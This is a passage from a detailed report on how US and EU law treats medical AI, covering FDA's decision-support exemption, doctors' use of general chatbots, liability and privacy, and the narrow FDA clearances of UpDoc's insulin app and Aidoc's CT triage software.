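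The change on time-critical decisions has less effect than it seems to. A function must meet all four conditions to be exempt, so one that failed two of them in 2022 because of urgency is still a device if it now fails only one.

### Whether instructions can keep a model inside the exemption

A maker might try to keep a language model within the exemption by telling it to answer only in ways FDA would accept. Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested this in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, March 2025). Weissman explains the study in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

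The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They wrote prompts in which a clinician described a case and asked for advice, then asked again as the patient's situation changed. They also gave the models either one or several examples of replies that would keep software outside FDA's definition of a device. Because the models' answers vary, they ran every combination of inputs five times.

Both models still gave device-like advice across many clinical settings, most often in emergencies. For a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considers reasonable for a bystander. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous line. Giving oxygen and placing a line are jobs for a trained clinician.

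These results are now hard to apply directly. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The researchers relied on prompts, but a company can also filter a model's answers or train it further. They also worked from FDA's 2022 guidance, so some of the non-urgent answers they counted as device-like might now qualify for enforcement discretion, although the emergency answers would not.

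The study also doesn't show that GPT-4 or Llama-3 was a device, because that depends on intended use. It does show that a maker who promises to stay within the exemption can't assume that the model's output will. Stricter compliance wouldn't always be better, because the useful reply in a cardiac arrest is a specific, urgent instruction, which the exemption rules out. Weissman suggests that regulators could treat advice for bystanders differently from advice for clinicians, since much of what the models recommended in emergencies was standard first aid, such as CPR.

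### Whether doctors can check a model's answer

The review condition is the most disputed for language models, because nobody can trace in detail how a model reached a particular answer. At the March town hall, FDA's Deoras said a function built on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, but there is disagreement about what "basis" means.

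On one reading, the basis of a recommendation is the evidence behind it. A doctor can check a colleague's recommendation by reading the study it relies on, without seeing how the colleague reached it. For the pneumonia patient, the doctor could open the cited guideline and the drug's label and compare the doses, which would expose an invented citation or a misread table. The FDA moved towards this reading in 2026, when it asked for background on the underlying sources. In its 2022 guidance, it had asked for the algorithm's logic or methods.

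On the other reading, the basis includes the steps from the evidence to the recommendation for a particular patient. FDA's examples still reflect that idea. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because doctors can't see the key variables behind its recommendations. Software that ranks treatments for depression also counts as a device, because it doesn't supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

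A chatbot with good citations could fix the problems with the depression software. The mammogram problem is harder because any rationale a language model writes is also generated text, and may not describe what produced the answer. The review article *A future role for health applications of large language models* lists poor explainability, variable output and invented facts among the obstacles to approving such products as medical devices.

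The first reading fits the statute better, since Congress wrote about the basis for the recommendations, not how the software works. But citations can only support what is in the answer. If the model overlooked a safer antibiotic or a dangerous interaction with another of the patient's drugs, every citation might still be accurate. To notice the omission, the doctor would have to know about it already or do the search that the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

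How doctors use these tools therefore matters. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described working out their own diagnosis first and then asking a language model to challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." These are doctors' own accounts, though, and people are poor judges of their own automation bias. A doctor who does form a diagnosis first has a decent chance of spotting an omission, but one who asks the chatbot because they don't know the answer has nothing to compare its response with.

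The law doesn't require anyone to find out whether doctors check the citations. The review condition concerns what the software is meant to enable, so a product can satisfy it even if few doctors ever open a citation. FDA says makers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's advice, but Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations for such testing. One useful test would be to insert wrong doses into otherwise normal answers, or remove warnings from them, and count how many doctors notice. Weissman criticizes FDA for not clearly defining what it means to understand the basis, and says its assumption that clinicians can't adequately review advice in time during emergencies also needs testing.

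Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return an exempt function to FDA's control, after notice and public comment, by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That finding needs evidence, but only device makers have to report injuries to FDA. At 30 million questions a month, an injury from one answer in 100,000 would mean 300 injured patients a month. If OpenEvidence is exempt, it would not have to report those injuries.

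## Doctors who use general-purpose models off-label

Many doctors also use chatbots that weren't built for medical work. Suppose a general practitioner (GP) has a patient who is tired, losing weight and low in sodium. The GP pastes the notes into a chatbot, which suggests Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, and the GP orders a blood test for it. This resembles off-label use, in which a doctor uses an authorized drug or device for a purpose outside its authorized labelling. Doctors do that lawfully every day, but the chatbot isn't authorized for any purpose, so no regulator has looked at it and nobody has to report harm it causes to patients.

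### How common it is

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72 percent of US physicians used at least one AI tool, up from 48 percent in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81 percent, for awareness or use of AI, also includes the 9 percent who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. Physicians most often used AI to summarize research and standards of care (39 percent, three times the 2024 figure), and 17 percent used it for help with diagnosis. The association didn't separate general chatbots from specialized software, so some of those 17 percent may be using authorized tools.

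In March 2026, 83 percent of 1,165 physicians in seven countries said they used ChatGPT and 36 percent said they used OpenEvidence, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*. Almost three quarters said AI influenced their clinical decisions, but only 12 percent said the influence was significant. Some of the ChatGPT users may have had the version for clinicians.

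*Clinician of the Future 2026*, a global survey of doctors and nurses by the publisher Elsevier, found that 49 percent used AI for work, compared with 92 percent of the physicians in EMARKETER's figures. The gap probably comes from who answered and how the question was worded. In both sets of figures, general tools were used more than clinical ones. Among Elsevier's AI users, 56 percent used general tools frequently or always, while 34 percent used clinical tools that often.

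The clearest figures on diagnosis come from Britain. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 GPs, a quarter of whom used generative AI in their practice. Of those users, 27 percent used it to suggest possible diagnoses, or about 7 percent of all the GPs surveyed, and 24 percent used it for treatment options. The share using it for diagnosis has probably risen since. Only 3 percent said their employer had prohibited these tools, but 85 percent said their employer hadn't encouraged them, and 95 percent had no training.

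Some clinicians break their employers' rules on AI. In December 2025 the publisher Wolters Kluwer surveyed 518 health care workers, about half of them administrators, for *Shadow AI*. Seventeen percent admitted to using an AI tool that their organization had not authorized, including 15 percent of those who treat patients. One in ten respondents had used such a tool for direct patient care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. About half of those who used unapproved tools wanted to work faster, and a third said that the approved tools were missing or didn't do what they needed. These numbers could be too low because people under-report breaking rules. But Wolters Kluwer sells an approved alternative, so it has a reason to make the problem look large.

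Employers have been slow to decide on AI tools. Only 8 percent of the 3,151 US members surveyed by the physicians' network Doximity called their institution's process for AI decisions clear. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* covers another survey, in which one physician complained that the hospital had been "evaluating AI tools" for two years. Another was using ChatGPT and OpenEvidence "on my own" in the meantime.

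### Why the term does not fit

Congress protected the off-label use of devices in section 396 of title 21 of the United States Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024). Under that section, nothing in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act restricts a practitioner's freedom to use a lawfully sold device on a patient for any illness, provided the two have a legitimate treatment relationship.

Doctors have this freedom because a particular patient's needs may differ from those of the population in the approved use, according to an FDA explanation quoted in Lachman Consultants' *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025). In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of FDA's task of regulating devices without interfering in medical practice.

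Section 396 covers only a "legally marketed device". A chatbot that its developer offers for no medical purpose isn't a device, so the section doesn't apply when the GP consults one. The GP doesn't need the section's protection, because the Act governs products and the companies that sell them, and doesn't stop a doctor from consulting a textbook, a search engine or a colleague. If FDA decided that the chatbot was a device, section 396 still wouldn't help, because a device without the authorization it needs is not legally marketed. FDA would then normally pursue the developer, not the doctor.

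A doctor who took an app that FDA cleared for insulin dosing in adults and used it for a child would be using it off-label. The GP's use of a general-purpose model falls outside the device system, so it isn't off-label use.

A drug example shows the practical difference. FDA approved amitriptyline for depression, and doctors often prescribe it for nerve pain. (Section 396 doesn't mention drugs, although the Drug and Device Law Blog describes plaintiffs who tried to apply it to them. Doctors' freedom to prescribe drugs off-label comes from state law and from FDA's lack of any general power over medical practice.) Trials in depression don't prove that amitriptyline relieves nerve pain, but doctors can learn from them which doses people tolerate and which side effects to watch for. The maker must also report any serious and unexpected reaction it hears of to FDA, even if the patient was taking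 the drug for pain.

| | Drug used off-label | Authorized device used off-label | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a regulator reviewed | Trials for at least one use | Depends on the device's class and route; often a comparison with a predicate | Nothing |
| What the doctor can read | Approved labelling with doses and warnings | Labelling with the indication and instructions | Terms of use |
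| Must the maker report serious harm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the maker change the product freely? | No, major changes need approval | No, significant changes may need a new authorization | Yes |

US hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. But if a GP decides against a cancer referral because of a chatbot's answer, neither the GP nor the developer has to report anything to FDA.

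### What a developer may tell doctors

Section 396 protects doctors, but its last sentence keeps the existing ban on promoting unapproved uses. A company that sells amitriptyline can't advertise it for nerve pain. The ban has limits because the US Constitution protects commercial speech. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned drug salesman Alfred Caronia's conviction for promoting an off-label use, because the government had prosecuted him for speech it hadn't shown to be false.

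In January 2025, FDA also finalized guidance on what companies may send to health care providers about unapproved uses of approved or cleared products. It covers journal reprints, clinical practice guidelines, reference texts and digital resources, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025). If a company follows the recommendations, FDA doesn't intend to treat the communication "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products* (2025) notes that FDA published the text for comment, not yet for implementation.

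The guidance doesn't help the developer of a general chatbot, because it applies only to products that already have an approved or cleared use. Amitriptyline's maker can send doctors a study on nerve pain because the drug is approved as an antidepressant. A general chatbot has no authorized use, so if its developer sends doctors a study of its diagnostic skill, the study may be evidence that the company intends the chatbot for diagnosis. That intent would make the chatbot a device unless an exemption applies.

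OpenAI offers verified US clinicians a free version of ChatGPT designed "to support clinical work at the time of care", according to its help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Its suggested uses include "reasoning through differentials", or working through the possible diagnoses. At launch in April 2026, the company said that physician advisers had tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6 percent of the responses safe and accurate, all but about 28, as TechTarget reported. OpenAI also says that millions of clinicians use ChatGPT every week, more than double the number a year earlier, according to Optometry Times (2026).

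A company that says all this clearly intends a medical purpose, so it can't argue that it lacks that intent. Its best argument is the exemption for clinical decision support, and the product seems designed to fit it, since it supplies citations and tells clinicians to verify what they read. A doctor who asks for a list of possible diagnoses is using the product as OpenAI suggests, so the use isn't off-label.

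The same doctor can switch back to ordinary ChatGPT from a menu. As Agkatsev and colleagues point out, OpenAI's policy for general users restricts tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policy may therefore allow a GP to use ChatGPT for such advice.

### When a hospital becomes the manufacturer

In the EU, the GP's use doesn't make the chatbot a medical device, because that status depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Agkatsev and colleagues still advise against relying on an uncertified tool for specific diagnoses or treatment recommendations, because they think the risk to patients is far too high.

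If a hospital connects a general-purpose model to its patient records, writes standing instructions telling the model to propose diagnoses, and gives the result to its doctors, the hospital has made software with a medical purpose. Under Article 5 of the MDR, a device that a hospital makes and uses itself counts as put into service, so the regulation applies to it. Mathes, Ferber and colleagues (2025) warn in *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* that modifying a general-purpose model, or just running one in-house, can also give a hospital duties under the AI Act.

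Article 5(5) spares hospitals most of the MDR's requirements, including the CE mark, for devices they make and use only in-house. The device must still meet the regulation's basic safety and performance requirements, and the hospital has to satisfy several conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It works under a suitable quality management system and documents the device's design, performance and intended purpose.
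- It justifies why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the same level of performance.
- It publishes a declaration about the device and answers the authorities' questions about it.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects what goes wrong.

The condition about equivalent devices will get harder to meet as companies certify their own language-model products. It is also debatable whether a hospital has made a device in-house when the model runs on another company's servers and that company can replace it. A hospital probably becomes a manufacturer if it instructs the system to list the most likely diagnoses for each patient, but not if it only buys licences for a general chatbot and lets staff use it.

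Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* discusses the equivalent question in the United States, which falls between FDA's power over devices and the states' power over medical practice. Federal law exempts licensed practitioners from registration, and so from 510(k) clearance, when they make devices solely for their own practice. This exemption would seem to cover a doctor who uses ChatGPT for Clinicians to build a customized assistant for their own patients, but it wouldn't cover a doctor who supplied the assistant to other practices.

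### NHS England and AI note-taking

England's health service has tried to stop the use of unregistered AI note-taking software, a narrower kind of tool than a general-purpose model. This software, also called ambient scribing, drafts the record from the audio of a consultation, usually with a language model. Under guidance NHS England issued in April 2025, software that only transcribes speech may fall outside medical device law, but software that uses generative AI to summarize the consultation is probably a device. Suppliers of summarizing software need at least Class I registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. In June, Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS bodies that clinicians were widely using tools that did not comply, and warned of risks to patient safety and data protection.

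Makers of Class I products normally do their own assessments, so registration means that the NHS has a company that accepts legal responsibility, but not that anyone independent has checked the summaries. Registration also depends on a supplier selling a note-taking product. If a GP pastes a transcript into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a summary, no one has offered the chatbot for that purpose, so there is no one to register it.

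### Who is liable when the advice is wrong

Under US malpractice law, the test is whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. Off-label prescribing is not negligent in itself, and consulting a chatbot presumably isn't either. The GP's action matters more than the source of the idea. A blood test for Addison's disease is ordinary care whoever suggested it, but if the GP cancelled a cancer referral because the chatbot suggested Addison's instead, the chatbot's answer would be a poor defence.

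Mathes and colleagues similarly write that clinicians in cancer care may be legally liable for acting on a model's recommendation, especially when it departs from established procedure. This is awkward because a chatbot is most useful to a doctor when it suggests something unusual. The doctor can reduce the risk by using the suggestion as a reason to investigate before treating.

European doctors are in a similar position. According to Agkatsev and colleagues, doctors may choose their methods and aren't responsible for technical defects in a device, but they are responsible for using a system without enough care or understanding. Medicine has no settled standard for using AI yet. A doctor who uses an untested method must tell the patient about its risks in detail, and the reviewers suggest that doctors check whether their professional insurance covers the remaining risk. A new EU product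 liability directive makes it easier to claim against the software's maker, because it counts software as a product and can shift the burden of proof. Member states have until December 2026 to adopt it, and it applies only to products sold after that.

No leading court decision yet addresses a doctor who relied on a general chatbot. The prominent lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice come from patients who consulted it themselves. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes one such case. A ruling in that case would do little to clarify what a doctor owes a patient. When the American Medical Association asked physicians which regulatory actions would make them trust AI more, they ranked clear liability rules first.

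The GP's most immediate legal problem may be patient privacy, because pasting a full set of notes into a personal account may break the law whatever the quality of the answer. US privacy law generally forbids sending identifiable patient records to an outside company without a contract that binds the company to protect them. OpenAI tells clinicians not to enter identifiable patient information, even in the clinicians' version, unless they have signed such a contract. EU law generally prohibits processing health data without a specific justification, such as the patient's consent.

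### Whether to tolerate it

In *Keeping Patients First* (2026), OpenAI argues that licensed clinicians should be free to use AI within their existing professional standards, which already require them to explain diagnoses and treatments. It opposes requiring them to disclose every use, arguing that patients would soon ignore the notices. OpenAI stands to gain from this policy, but its argument has merit. A busy GP often has no other source of a second opinion, and doctors can check a suggested diagnosis with tests they already trust. Bans are also hard to enforce because doctors can use these models on their own phones.

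The argument is weaker when the doctor can't easily check the answer. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* (Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues, 2026) tested three freely available chatbots on scanned heart tracings from 264 children. Three paediatric cardiologists decided the correct reading of each. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, missed 75 of the 144 clinically significant abnormalities. Gemini 3 flagged all 22 urgent cases, but it also flagged 169 of the 242 others, so a warning from it was weak evidence of urgency. The study used versions from November 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but doctors have no good way to know because no one has to test a new version before it replaces the old one.

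Software sold to US doctors to interpret tracings would fail the signals condition and count as a device. A doctor who uploads a tracing to a general chatbot gets the same function without the device review. The case for tolerating off-label use is much stronger when a GP asks for a list of possible diagnoses and then tests them.

Lists of approved tools are the most common proposal for controlling such use. Wolters Kluwer recommends that hospitals set clear rules, write them with the clinicians who will use the tools, and keep watching for unapproved tools. It also recommends purpose-built tools, which it sells. A list can solve the privacy problem, since the hospital signs the contract, and doctors know which tools they may use. But most hospitals can't test a general model on everything their doctors might ask.

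Hospitals could learn more from supervised trials of their own. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) covers two months in which a hospital medicine division at the Mayo Clinic had access to a general-purpose model. Doctors used it mostly for clinical reasoning and administrative work at first, then shifted towards documentation, summaries and research. They valued the time it saved and worried mainly about invented facts, unclear sources and privacy. With 20 people answering the first survey and 17 the second, the study can't show whether patients did better or worse.

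A registry could begin to answer that. Hospitals would record the cases in which a model's answer changed a diagnosis or treatment, then check later whether the change was right. This is practical only with approved accounts, where the hospital can keep the prompts and the model's version, which it can't do when a doctor uses a personal phone. Filling in forms would also add work for doctors who took up AI to save time, so hospitals might do better to review a random sample of conversations.

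Errors need to be reported beyond the hospital where they occur, because one hospital may never see the same error twice. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey ranked monitoring after release, including reports of harm, second, after liability rules. OpenAI's blueprint supports public reporting of results from government pilots and monitoring of AI systems that FDA reviews, but it proposes no duty to report injuries involving general chatbots. A doctor who finds a faulty thermometer can report it to FDA, and its maker has to look into the complaint. A doctor who gets a dangerous answer from a general chatbot can tell the developer, but device law does not require the developer to investigate or to warn other doctors.

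## UpDoc and Aidoc: narrow FDA clearances for products built on large models

UpDoc and Aidoc have both obtained FDA 510(k) clearance for products built on large models. UpDoc's app helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, and Aidoc's software checks CT scans for urgent problems. In both cases, FDA cleared far fewer tasks than the underlying model could be used for. No regulator has reviewed the chatbots that a GP might paste notes into.

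### How UpDoc calculates a dose

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical device software that uses "patient-facing large language models". The FDA had received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the software on 23 December (FDA, 2025). The app is available only by prescription to adults with type 2 diabetes.

The clinician uses a web portal and the patient uses a phone app. Both connect to a cloud application with two parts, which FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* calls a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. FDA's documents don't explain how the two divide the work. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from those documents and UpDoc's patents that the language model probably turns what the patient types or says into structured entries,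 such as a glucose reading or a missed dose, and fixed rules then calculate the insulin dose.

The rules come from the doctor. For a patient who takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day, the doctor might set a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL for glucose before breakfast and tell the software to add two units when recent readings average above 130. If the readings average 160, the app gives a new dose of 22 units. The dose calculation is deterministic, so the same entries always produce the same dose. By default the software won't change a dose by more than 20 percent at once, or four units here, though the doctor can set a different limit. Increases come three to ten days apart, depending on the insulin. The software can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the doctor.

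UpDoc handles symptoms more strictly. It records whether a symptom is present but doesn't try to explain it. If the doctor's plan covers the symptom, the software may change the dose, or lock and send the patient for medical attention. Otherwise, it always locks. A patient who mentioned unexplained weight loss to ChatGPT would probably get a discussion of possible causes, whereas UpDoc would stop and tell the patient to seek care.

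### What FDA reviewed

UpDoc's predicate was the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator from Hygieia in which patients enter their readings on a keypad. UpDoc argued that the two products do the same job and differ mainly in UpDoc's voice and chat interfaces and extra safety features. FDA put both in the category for drug dose calculators, which falls under a regulation written for lung-function calculators.

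This is a little surprising, because FDA suggested in 2024 that a non-generative product probably could not serve as a predicate for a generative one. The most likely explanation is that fixed rules still determine UpDoc's dose, so FDA could treat the conversation as a new way of entering data. Innolitics thinks this is why UpDoc didn't need a De Novo request.

The evidence was correspondingly modest. FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". UpDoc supplied software documentation, a risk analysis, cybersecurity testing and human-factors studies, in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. FDA concluded that they could use the device without errors that would endanger patients, but it did not publish how many people took part or how many mistakes they made.

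Neither FDA's decision summary nor the company's own summary, which FDA published with the clearance letter, contains the phrase "language model". The closest terms are "UpDoc Agent" and "voice or chat interfaces". Innolitics cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and models from Google, but no FDA document identifies the model in the cleared version. FDA's reviewers also saw nonpublic files, so they may have known and asked much more than the summaries show.

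The public can't check how accurately the model records what patients tell it. Innolitics sees this as the main remaining risk. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the software records 150, the average rises and the rules may add insulin that the patient doesn't need. The 20 percent limit keeps that mistake small. A missed symptom could matter more. A patient might say they felt shaky last night, which can be a sign of low blood sugar, but are fine now. If the model doesn't log the symptom, the software won't lock, and the calculator will work correctly from an incomplete record. The model might also misstate the dose to the patient, unless UpDoc has fixed the wording of that message in advance.

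UpDoc's announcement cites a clinical trial that its founders led at Stanford, in which a voice app on a smart speaker told patients their insulin dose (Stanford Medicine Magazine, *Alexa, manage my diabetes*). Patients using the app reached their best dose sooner, took their insulin more reliably and had better glucose control than patients with usual care, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). This is good evidence that adjusting insulin by protocol between visits helps patients. But the trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before UpDoc launched publicly with language models, and it was not part of the evidence for clearance. *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, published by UpDoc investor Oxeon, overstates the connection by describing the company's platform as validated in the trial.

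The company's marketing also covers more than the clearance does. The June announcement describes software that adjusts medications, triggers follow-up tests and documents the whole episode in the patient's record, while FDA cleared only insulin instructions. Some of the other functions, such as record-keeping, may not need clearance, but selling the software to adjust heart drugs would be a new intended use and require a new application.

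### Why official accounts said no generative device existed

The Congressional Research Service report that found no authorized generative device is dated 10 June 2026, nearly six months after FDA cleared UpDoc. The Service could not easily have known about the clearance, because UpDoc announced it only two weeks after the report. FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled devices from public information, and UpDoc's public documents describe a dose calculator that patients can talk to. Journalists working from those documents would also have found no authorized generative device.

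On the day of the announcement, Innolitics wrote that it couldn't tell whether UpDoc meant the December clearance or a newer one that FDA had yet to publish. Law firms soon took it to mean the December clearance, including McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe in its weekly blog.

Whether UpDoc's app is a generative device also depends on the definition. It is one if the term covers any device that contains a generative model, but probably isn't if the medical output must come from that model, since a calculator determines the dose. FDA has not settled the definition through this clearance. In August it was still asking the public how to regulate generative devices, and Covington observed that the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to them.

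### Aidoc's one model and many clearances

Aidoc, a company based in Tel Aviv, uses a large model called CARE to analyse medical images, not to hold conversations. Aidoc calls CARE a foundation model, though it is general only within medical imaging. For each condition, the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on labelled scans, then locks the result so that it stops learning.

The product, BriefCase-Triage, checks CT scans while they wait for a radiologist and sends an alert when it detects a possible urgent finding. It never removes a scan from the queue or moves one down, so if it misses an urgent finding, a radiologist still reads that scan in the usual order. The alert includes a low-quality preview image labelled as not for diagnosis.

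Aidoc (2025) announced the first clearance of a product built on CARE in February 2025, for rib fractures. In May, FDA cleared a version for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. In the test described in FDA's summary, three radiologists determined which of 509 scans showed a dissection. The software missed 15 of the 205 that did and raised a false alarm on 22 of the other 304.

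The summary also estimates that only 24.7 percent of alerts would be correct in practice, even though those figures look strong. Dissections are rare, appearing in roughly one of every 40 scans by this estimate, so even a low false-alarm rate produces about three false alerts for each true one. That may be tolerable if the alerts keep dissections from waiting in a queue.

As with UpDoc, this summary does not identify what the software was built on, referring only to an "artificial intelligence algorithm". In the next summary, Aidoc used the dissection product as its predicate and described both products as fine-tuned from a foundation model.

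That next clearance came on 7 January 2026 and covered eleven findings, according to FDA. A further clearance added four. FDA dated its letter 26 March, but RegDataLab's *510(k) K253578*, which reproduces the database entry, gives 26 February as the decision date. In the table, sensitivity is the share of scans with the condition that the software flagged, and specificity is the share of scans without it that the software did not flag.

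| Clearance | Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Aortic dissection | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| January 2026 | Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| | Abscess in the abdomen or pelvis | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| | Appendicitis | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| | Bowel with poor blood supply, or gas in its wall | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| | Kidney stone causing a blockage | 94.0% | 96.9% |
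| | Small bowel obstruction | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| | Large bowel obstruction | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| | Spleen injury | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| | Liver injury | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| | Kidney injury | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| | Pelvic fracture | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Early 2026 | Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| | Fluid around the heart | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| | Large aortic aneurysm | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Shoulder fracture or dislocation | 97.8% | 99.3% |

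For each of the fifteen findings in 2026, Aidoc tested the software on 280 scans, about half of them with the condition. The scans came from six US sites, and the company kept them separate from its training data. Because one scan can serve for several findings, the eleven tests needed only 1,769 different scans instead of 3,080.

The predicate for all fifteen was the aortic dissection product. Appendicitis and aortic dissection have little in common medically, but FDA accepted Aidoc's argument that the intended use was the same, because the software flags an urgent scan for a specialist to read. A rival, a2z, got clearance for a product covering seven CT findings in much the same way. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* predicts that many foundation model developers will start with limited triage claims and expand them later.

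Because each finding was tested separately, the results don't show how often a scan with none of the eleven conditions would get at least one false alert. The false alert rate for any one condition is between 0.7 and 4.3 percent, but the software checks for all eleven. If the errors all fell on the same scans, about 4 percent of scans with none of the conditions would get a false alert. If the errors never overlapped, about 27 percent would. Errors tend to cluster, so the true rate is probably well below 27 percent. Aidoc says on its website that the model cuts false alarms roughly tenfold.

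The evidence on speed has a similar gap. Alerts from the eleven-finding product took 45 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds for its predicate, and both are fast enough to be useful. But the study measured only how soon alerts arrived, not whether radiologists then read the scans sooner or patients did better.

### What a breakthrough designation grants

FDA named Aidoc's eleven-finding product a breakthrough device on 7 August 2025, before clearing it, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). FDA gives this designation to devices that may improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating diseases. The designation gives the maker faster review and more contact with FDA staff while the company prepares its application. It also let FDA consider many of Aidoc's findings in a single submission, as the trade magazine 24x7 reported.

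The designation doesn't allow the maker to sell the device. FDA grants it on the device's promise, often from early data, and the maker still has to show through one of the ordinary routes that the device meets the legal standard. Aidoc received its clearance five months after the designation. Medicare has since agreed to pay hospitals extra for using the product on eligible inpatients for three years from 1 October 2026, AuntMinnie reports.

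FDA gave RecovryAI's patient-facing generative AI application a breakthrough designation in March 2026 but had not authorized it when the Congressional Research Service described it in June. A doctor can prescribe UpDoc's app but could not prescribe RecovryAI's, although a press release about a designation can sound a lot like one about a clearance.

Generative radiology products are at the same stage. In March, FDA gave breakthrough device designation to Cognita's chest X-ray model, reportedly the first generative model in radiology to receive it (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). On 25 June, the day of UpDoc's announcement, Aidoc (2026) said FDA had also designated First Read, which drafts the text of chest X-ray reports. The designation covers four life-threatening findings, and the product remains investigational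 (MedTech Spectrum, *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting*). A radiologist has to approve each draft. Aidoc acknowledges that generated reports bring errors and automation bias (Hall, 2026, *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*).

In August 2026, FDA cleared a DeepHealth tool that finds and characterizes lesions on breast ultrasound and then creates the report, according to *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (Reuter, 2026). The tool covers one organ and one kind of abnormality, so DeepHealth can test its reports against a short list of correct answers.

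### What the clearances prove about the models

UpDoc's clearance is almost no evidence that its language model has medical knowledge, since d-Nav does nearly the same job with a keypad. FDA found that patients can use UpDoc's app safely and that the app is equivalent to a calculator already on sale. The clearance does not endorse the language model's medical judgement, because the app does not use that judgement to set the dose.

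Aidoc's results do provide some evidence about its model, because the company tested the model's own output. Fifteen accurate detectors built on one base model suggest that the base is good, but they don't show that a sixteenth would work. Aidoc chooses which findings to submit, and a detector that performed badly in development would never appear in FDA's files. Each clearance covers only the fine-tuned version for the listed findings, not anything else the base model might recognize.

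Neither company had to show that patients do better with its product, which is usual for 510(k) clearance, though Aidoc did publish its product's accuracy. Almost all FDA-authorized AI devices were validated only on accuracy or similar stand-ins for patient benefit, according to a study summarized in epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026).

UpDoc's design works only for decisions that fixed rules can make from a few inputs. Insulin adjustment suits it unusually well because doctors already follow written protocols for it. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, sees potential in many other chronic diseases, and blood pressure drugs seem a plausible next step. But there is no formula for finding the cause of a patient's fatigue, so a product that did this would have to rely on the model's reasoning instead of a calculator.

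Aidoc plans to extend CARE to all CT and X-ray work, and each added finding needs its own test set and its own radiologists to establish the correct answers. This method is feasible for dozens of findings but harder to apply to free text. Aidoc can measure how often First Read's drafts correctly report a collapsed lung, but a chest X-ray report also comments on the heart, the bones and the position of any tubes. If the drafts cover those too, a test of four findings would leave most of the sentences unexamined. The method is harder still to apply to a chatbot that answers any medical question, because there is no set list of findings to test.

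Steptoe expects companies to let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product. McGuireWoods thinks state laws on who may practise medicine will keep a clinician in charge. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system, which would go beyond its cleared design. Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have joined the project. The 510(k) route allows small steps from one cleared device to the next, but software that chooses the treatment plan has a different intended use from software that follows one. d-Nav therefore could not serve as its predicate, and UpDoc would probably need De Novo authorization or premarket approval, with evidence about the model's own decisions.

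## Predetermined change control plans and updates to the underlying model

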